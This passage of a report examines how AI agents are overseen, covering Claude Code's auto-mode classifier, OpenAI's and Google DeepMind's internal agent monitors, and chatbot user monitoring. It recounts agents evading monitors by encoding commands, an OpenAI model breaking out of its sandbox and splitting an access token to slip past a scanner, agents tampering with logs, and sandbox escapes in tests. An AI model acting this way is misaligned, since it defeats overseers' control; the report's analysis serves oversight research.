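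Some users had stopped reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that flaws in user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the agent acted without prompting the user. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had little basis for judging it.

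Developers who review code carefully do not seem to review agents' actions much more closely than others do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, but they give little reason to think that more warnings would help.

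Software that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse by treating inattentive clicks as signs of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode puts each action through a sequence of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter.

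1. *Written rules.* Users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or always require a prompt.
2. *The allowlist.* Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
3. *Edits inside the project.* Claude Code can change most files in the project folder freely, because developers can review and undo those changes with version control, which keeps a history of the code.
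4. *The fast filter.* Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier is itself a language model. It first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
5. *The reasoning stage.* If the fast filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it gives a final answer.

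Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. Claude Code reads the relevant files and edits one, and neither action reaches the classifier. It then runs the project's tests, which the fast filter allows. When it tries to delete a batch of branches from the team's shared server, the fast filter flags the command. The reasoning stage then blocks it because the deletion can't be undone and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The branch deletion comes from Anthropic's log of real incidents.

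At the reasoning stage, the classifier checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise, and it does not count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

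Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would want, or it may make a mistake about what an action will affect. Somebody may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeagerness and mistakes, because it had real examples of both.

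### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's messages because the agent might argue, wrongly but persuasively, that the user had already agreed to something. The classifier judges actions without the agent's reasoning, so it complements monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Claude Code also withholds from the classifier the contents of files, web pages and command results, which is where an attacker's instructions would be. The classifier usually doesn't need them. If a planted note contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the note, but it does receive the command that would send the passwords, which nothing in the user's request calls for.

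The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked the name up or invented it. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier everything, it caught fewer overeager actions. When given only the agent's actions and no user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

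A separate program scans files and web pages for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Anthropic has also given the classifier more context since March. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

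### Deny and continue

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task instead of working around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny and continue". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

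The limit of three makes sense because the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked 0.4% of them. If these errors were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore mean either that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier is missing relevant information, such as the fact that a storage service belongs to the user's company, and a person can resolve either problem. MCAS had no such limit and kept repeating its command while the pilots tried to counteract it.

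An automated run usually has no one to ask for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and keeps working. This keeps long overnight jobs from stopping over a false alarm, but an agent can keep accumulating refusals without anyone finding out until later.

### What the reasoning stage costs

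Anthropic's March account gives error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can cancel a block but can't add one, so it can reduce false alarms but can only increase misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent then tries to overwrite the code's shared history, and the classifier treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version that did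 more good than harm.

The 17% is a rough estimate, based on 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

The false-alarm rate of 0.4% applies to each action, and a long session contains many. If a session has 200 checks and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block is

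$$1-(1-0.004)^{200}\approx 0.55.$$

If every false block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail. With deny and continue, a false block usually leads to one retry. In practice the errors are probably not independent. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's own server will block every upload to it, so some users will get many false blocks and others none.

Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid retries, even though a retry takes little effort, because false blocks count toward the session's limit of 20 blocks. The fast filter alone would produce about 17 false blocks in 200 checks. A few real blocks would then bring the session to that limit, and the user would have to approve prompts again.

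The cost formula from the beginning of the report gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is dangerous (Anthropic has not published the real share). Over 1,000 checks, the reasoning stage prevents about 81 false blocks but lets through an extra 0.1 dangerous actions, so it is worth having if a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. If each false block wastes a minute, that is 13 hours of work. Losing an old branch would probably do less harm than that, but losing a customer database would do far more. Anthropic accordingly advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers use.

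### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what people would have caught. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it published an experiment on how carefully people review actions.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was fake, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the whole table.

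| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If auto mode and the testers had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so reviewers like these would add very little as a second check.

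The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because testers should have rejected every one of these commands.

Anthropic, which sells the product, designed and reported the study. The setting was also artificial, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. Developers at work would probably catch more, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier, and the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gives no evidence that they are that careful.

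The experiment compared auto mode with typical reviewers, so it doesn't show how a careful reviewer would do. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the reviewers rejected, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Excessive rejection is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, because its false-alarm rate in March was low. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, agrees in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

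### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

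This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what triggers a flag in each mode. The real difference between the modes could be smaller than it looks, or could be reversed.

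### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests for its August announcement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its model to do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

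The other company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. But with the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show little about the classifier. The effect was clearer for a similar automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on.

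Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left out how far the agent could go or what it could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of those never reached the classifier. Of all the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so on these tasks it barely distinguished dangerous actions from harmless ones.

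Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks. When a request doesn't specify which server the user means, the commands alone may not show it. Still, Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the user hasn't specified as unauthorised, and an overeager agent is most likely to go too far when a request is vague. Anthropic has changed the rules and the model since April, so the current version may do better.

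In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to meet a reasonable request, or an instruction planted in the project, leads to harm. The agent did harm in somewhat fewer tasks with auto mode than with no approval at all (14.8% against 19.7%), but it also completed substantially fewer tasks safely (44% against 57.4%). The runs without approval used different software around the agent, so these differences may not be due to auto mode alone. Both the agent and the classifier also ran on other companies' models, so the result is more informative about the design of auto mode than about how well it works with Claude.

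Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that any reviewer, human or machine, who reads only the text of a command is missing information, because the same command can have different effects in different projects. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and then keeps the result or rolls it back. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and left everything else in Claude Code the same, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10%. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. A message already sent to an outside server can't be rolled back, so Caper has to cut off the network while it tests a command.

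### Who sets the rules

Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which explains how to work out what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Users and administrators can add to the rest in ordinary prose, listing the servers and code repositories they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some prohibitions are stronger than others.

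| Prohibition | Example | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's deny rule, applied before the classifier | Any command the organisation forbids | Nothing the user does in the session |
| Hard denial | Sending private code or passwords to an outside service | Nothing in auto mode; the user has to leave it or run the command personally |
| Soft denial | Overwriting the shared history of the code | A written exception, or a message from the user naming that exact action |

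Developers can add to an administrator's entries for the classifier but can't remove them. However, a developer's exception can still override an administrator's soft denial, so an organisation that wants a firm limit has to use one of the stronger forms of denial. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone.

Auto mode can be stricter than the settings it replaces. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules, often very broad, that approved some shell commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

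Some evidence supports not leaving all the rules to users. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than requiring their approval for each action or having a model review each one.

The threshold for danger depends on phrases such as "err on the side of blocking" and on how the model interprets them, since nobody sets a numerical one. Changing the model can therefore move the threshold even if the rules stay the same. Anthropic measured its March error rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the old rates may no longer apply.

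Anthropic also decides how to weigh interruptions against accidents, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, which makes the product more useful for long jobs. A harmful action that the classifier fails to block may affect a developer's colleagues or customers, who have no say in the settings. The default block rules give them some protection, for example by stopping the agent from modifying shared systems or deleting jobs it didn't create.

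Auto mode became the default within months. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that users had to switch on, and recommended running it in isolated environments. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs and organisations with settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

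Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Anyone in auto mode can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, or approve a blocked action so the agent can retry it. They can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, such as publish code, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block it. But the software may shorten a long conversation and drop that message, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

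## Monitoring AI agents inside AI companies

AI companies use agents, including models they have not released, for their own coding and research. At OpenAI, a second AI model monitors these agents, and the company decides for itself when to stop them. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, whereas Claude Code removes its agent's reasoning before auto mode's classifier judges an action. OpenAI initially built the monitor to review sessions that had already ended.

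### How OpenAI's monitor works

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered 99.9% of its internal coding sessions. After a session, the monitor received the whole record, including the agent's commands and their results, and its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models. It looked for signs that the agent had acted against the wishes of its user or the company, graded their severity, and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

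The system monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from OpenAI's own tests of the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

The monitor found agents that encoded their commands to evade monitors, called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent, after being asked "What is the time" hundreds of times, began replying with instructions to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. It concluded that its models were too eager to finish their tasks and found no sign that they had other aims, such as self-preservation.

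How reassuring this is depends on what the monitor missed. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to control its internal agents, and uses three metrics: coverage (the share of activity monitored), recall (the share of misbehaviour caught) and response time. OpenAI published figures for coverage and response time but not for recall, which is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the cases a monitor missed. OpenAI did report that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as further cases. But employees only report what they notice, so the monitor may do worse on subtler cases.

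Improving recall would probably catch more misbehaviour than closing the last gap in coverage. If unmonitored sessions are like the rest, the share of misbehaviour that the system catches is coverage multiplied by recall. With a recall of 80%, extending coverage from 99.9% to 100% would catch another 0.08% of cases, while raising recall to 90% would catch about another 10%. However, the unmonitored sessions came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which may differ from the rest. At 99.9% coverage, up to 20,000 of every 20 million sessions would also go unmonitored.

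If the strongest model is used as the monitor and is also the one doing the work, it might not report itself if it has begun to scheme. The argument for using it is that stronger models are better monitors. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had OpenAI models review ChatGPT conversations and grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 7. GPT-5's grades were closer to human experts' grades than those of two older models were, and it was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. OpenAI's compromise is to check each session several times with different monitors, including older models. More computing time can partly make up for an older monitor's weakness. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors did better against a strong agent when they had more computing time to reason.

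### Why the reasoning is worth reading

A monitor could read only an agent's actions, as auto mode's classifier does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, explains why a model might reveal its plans in this way. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, which processes text through a fixed stack of layers in order. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. When a task needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

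This helps monitors detect long and difficult plans, because the agent has to write part of the plan down. It helps much less with harmful actions the agent can easily work out without writing anything.

### The model OpenAI withdrew

In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying to get out.

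In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

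In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A security scanner blocked the attempt because the command contained an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

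OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company cut off access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, since its models had been worse at this the longer they worked.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session as it develops and can pause it. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
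- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the agent and the monitor had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

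OpenAI gave no counts for the replay. The company had designed the safeguards around the incidents it replayed, so the replay can't show how well they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access, which is more useful evidence but covers only what its monitors and employees noticed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model but objected to its return. He argues that the changes mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to reduce its tendency to make them, which will become more dangerous as models improve. The token incident supports his view. The model wrote that it was getting around a scanner, so a better memory for instructions would not have helped. It might have helped in the GitHub case, where the model followed the contest's instructions instead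 of OpenAI's.

OpenAI withdrew the model and brought it back without needing anyone's permission. It later paused training of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

### Reviewing, pausing and blocking

AI companies monitor their agents at different stages, and each method has different limitations. OpenAI's first monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, while its new one can pause them. Auto mode blocks individual actions before they happen.

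| | Delay before the intervention | Cost | Harm that can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | The rest of the session, plus the time a reviewer needs | The agent never waits, and the monitor reads each record once | Anything the agent does during the session |
| Pause in mid-task | The time until the next check | The monitor rereads a growing record, and a false alarm stops the job until the user looks at it | Whatever the agent does between checks |
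| Block each action | None | Every action waits for a check | Dangerous actions that the monitor wrongly allows |

OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. Publishing a good idea in a contest did little damage, but the same delay would have been much worse if the submission had contained passwords or private code. A review after the session would have come too late, whereas a monitor that checked every few minutes would have had about an hour to notice the submitting model's search for a way out.

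Blocking every action looks safest, but the token incident shows its limits. The scanner did block the first attempt, and the model then found a way to do the same thing in steps that the scanner allowed. To recognise this, a monitor has to connect each step with what came before, which is expensive. If it rereads the full record before each of $n$ actions, the number of entries it reads is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

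A monitor that rereads the whole log before each action in a 5,000-action session reads about 12.5 million entries, compared with 5,000 for a single review at the end. Checking after every 100 actions would reduce the total to 127,500, or about 1% as many. Software can reuse some of the earlier work, so the real difference is smaller. If the agent has to wait two seconds for a check before each action, the session also takes almost three hours longer.

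It therefore makes sense to combine the methods, with a quick check before irreversible actions and a slower monitor that follows the whole session. Shah and Flynn propose a similar division. They consider it enough to review low-risk, reversible actions later and repair any damage, but they want a monitor to block the most dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen.

Delays can be much longer than OpenAI's 30 minutes. During tests of their hacking skills in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case, OpenAI models spent a weekend getting into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a test. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that detection took at least several days in all of that summer's known incidents, and weeks or months in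 some. The attacked organisations had no way to pause the models.

### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, published in June 2026, treats an internal agent like an employee who has access to the office and may turn out to be disloyal. It aims for safeguards that would work even if agents were disloyal, but it doesn't assume that they are.

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what an agent has done in a session. Google's roadmap adds thresholds based on what a model is capable of doing, so safeguards can be set before the model does anything wrong. The model's ability to evade detection determines its detection level, from D1 to D4, and its ability to carry out an attack determines its response level, from R1 to R3. A model that could do great damage but can't hide its reasoning would need fast responses and only simple monitors.

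At the lower detection levels, monitors can rely on the chain of thought. As models become better at hiding their reasoning, or at managing without it, Google plans to rely more on their behaviour and possibly on their internal workings. The responses include delayed alerts, limits on access and the ability to shut an agent down, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. This arrangement avoids applying the strictest monitoring to every model, but it depends on measuring capabilities correctly. If tests underestimate a model's ability to evade monitoring, the model would get a monitor that it can evade.

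When Google published the roadmap, its monitor for internal coding agents was a prototype that reviewed sessions after a delay and passed its findings to people. Google had used it to analyse a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were overeager, much as OpenAI had found. Google used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. This monitor can respond to problems such as unintended data deletion.

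By October, Google had a dedicated team to respond to alerts from its monitors, according to the safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google also avoids training its models against the monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage from the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### How an intervention can spoil its own signal

This rule exists because a company that trains its model not to misbehave may instead teach it to hide the misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader lowers the score whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Training strengthens whichever change is easier to learn. If the model learns to mention cheating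 less, the monitor loses its best evidence, and anyone who counts only the cases the model mentions will think the penalty worked.

According to OpenAI's report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company's earlier research showed that a model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought during training.

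But OpenAI broke this policy by accident. A new automated check found that graders had scored the chain of thought during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI was using as its monitor in March. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how easily a monitor can tell what a model is doing), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

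This result is consistent with the earlier research, because the damage probably depends on what the grader rewards. A penalty for mentioning misbehaviour discourages the sentences a monitor would look for. A grader that scores reasoning for something else, such as clarity, is less likely to train a model to leave those sentences out. The amount of pressure from the grader also matters, and OpenAI expects that enough of it would make models harder to monitor.

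Monitorability can also fall on some tasks even when the average barely changes. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no grading of the reasoning, did not materially reduce monitorability overall. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI's finding therefore shows that a small amount of accidental grading need not be disastrous, but it is weak evidence that grading reasoning is safe.

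OpenAI still tries to avoid grading the chain of thought, just as Google avoids training against its monitors. Both companies therefore give up a direct way of using their best evidence of misbehaviour. They can still use an alert to pause a session, call a person or repair the environment that made cheating possible. OpenAI's use of incidents to build new tests is harder to judge, because if the company trains a model until it passes those tests, the model might learn to behave better, or only to avoid the particular signs that the tests detect.

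An agent can also adapt within a single session, without any training. The withdrawn model could work out from the blocked command what the scanner was looking for. Auto mode tells its agent the reason for each block, which helps an honest agent find a safer method but could also help a dishonest one get around the block. Having a person step in after a set number of blocks reduces this risk.

### Wider coverage, less to read

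Outside testers found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This extends monitoring to models still in training or testing. Incidents that summer had shown that an agent can do harm at these stages, long before its release.

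But OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The Stack reported that when Astra misbehaved, its reasoning was often shorter and left out the evidence a monitor needs, and was sometimes almost empty. OpenAI told Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that the change was not intentional. It links the change to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. If that is right, a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even if the company never penalises what the model writes there.

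Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had similar results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier could do this only with problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

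AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Because this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it was told to escape, these results don't show how often the model would try in normal use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

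Models may also change what they write when they know they are being monitored. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present. Some of its agents had also tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they still wrote openly about what they were doing. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its recorded reasoning.

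AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it also warns that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning. Google's plan to inspect the internal workings of models that hide their reasoning therefore relies on tools that are not yet sufficient on their own.

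## Chatbots that monitor their users

AI companies monitor their chatbots' users as well as their own agents. Software checks conversations for signs of distress or violence and for very long use, and responses range from suggesting a break to reporting the user to the police. Judging a person from a conversation is harder than judging an agent from its log, because the log records what the agent did. Someone who describes a shooting to a chatbot may be planning one, writing a thriller or recounting a nightmare, and the company can't observe what they do after closing the app.

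In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose conversations involved gun violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From a break reminder to the police

ChatGPT's users can meet seven kinds of response, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Trigger | Who takes the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A long session | Software |
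| Crisis resources, such as a local helpline | Signs of distress or self-harm | Software |
| End of the conversation | Signs of a fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Software |
| Pause of the account | Several conversations ended for that reason | OpenAI hasn't specified |
| Alert to a parent | Possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's | Human reviewers, after software flags the case |
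| Ban | A serious breach of the rules, such as using ChatGPT to plan violence | Human reviewers, after software flags the case |
| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI staff, after a longer investigation |

Most of these measures appear in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025 without specifying a number of minutes. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI announced the automatic endings and pauses in October 2026.

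Software mostly acts alone where a mistake does little harm, such as displaying a needless helpline number. For bans and police reports, reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a longer investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. Ending a conversation automatically is harder to fit into this pattern, because a mistake could harm a user in distress.

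Some dangers only emerge over many conversations. OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that builds up over time. The summaries have a similar aim to CUSUM's running total, but a model interprets the evidence and nobody sets an allowance.

Parents can't read their teenager's conversations, and alerts contain only what OpenAI thinks they need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026, OpenAI also tells parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Parents receive these notices only if the family has linked its accounts. For adults, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. This is the least intrusive way to involve another person, because the user chooses who it is.

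Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI can restore their accounts. An appeal is of little use against a police report, because OpenAI can't take back a name it has given to the police.

### What is known about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed a parent and a stepbrother at the family home. Van Rootselaar then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local school, and died by suicide. The Independent reported these details from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

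O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a report. After the police published the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had also used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

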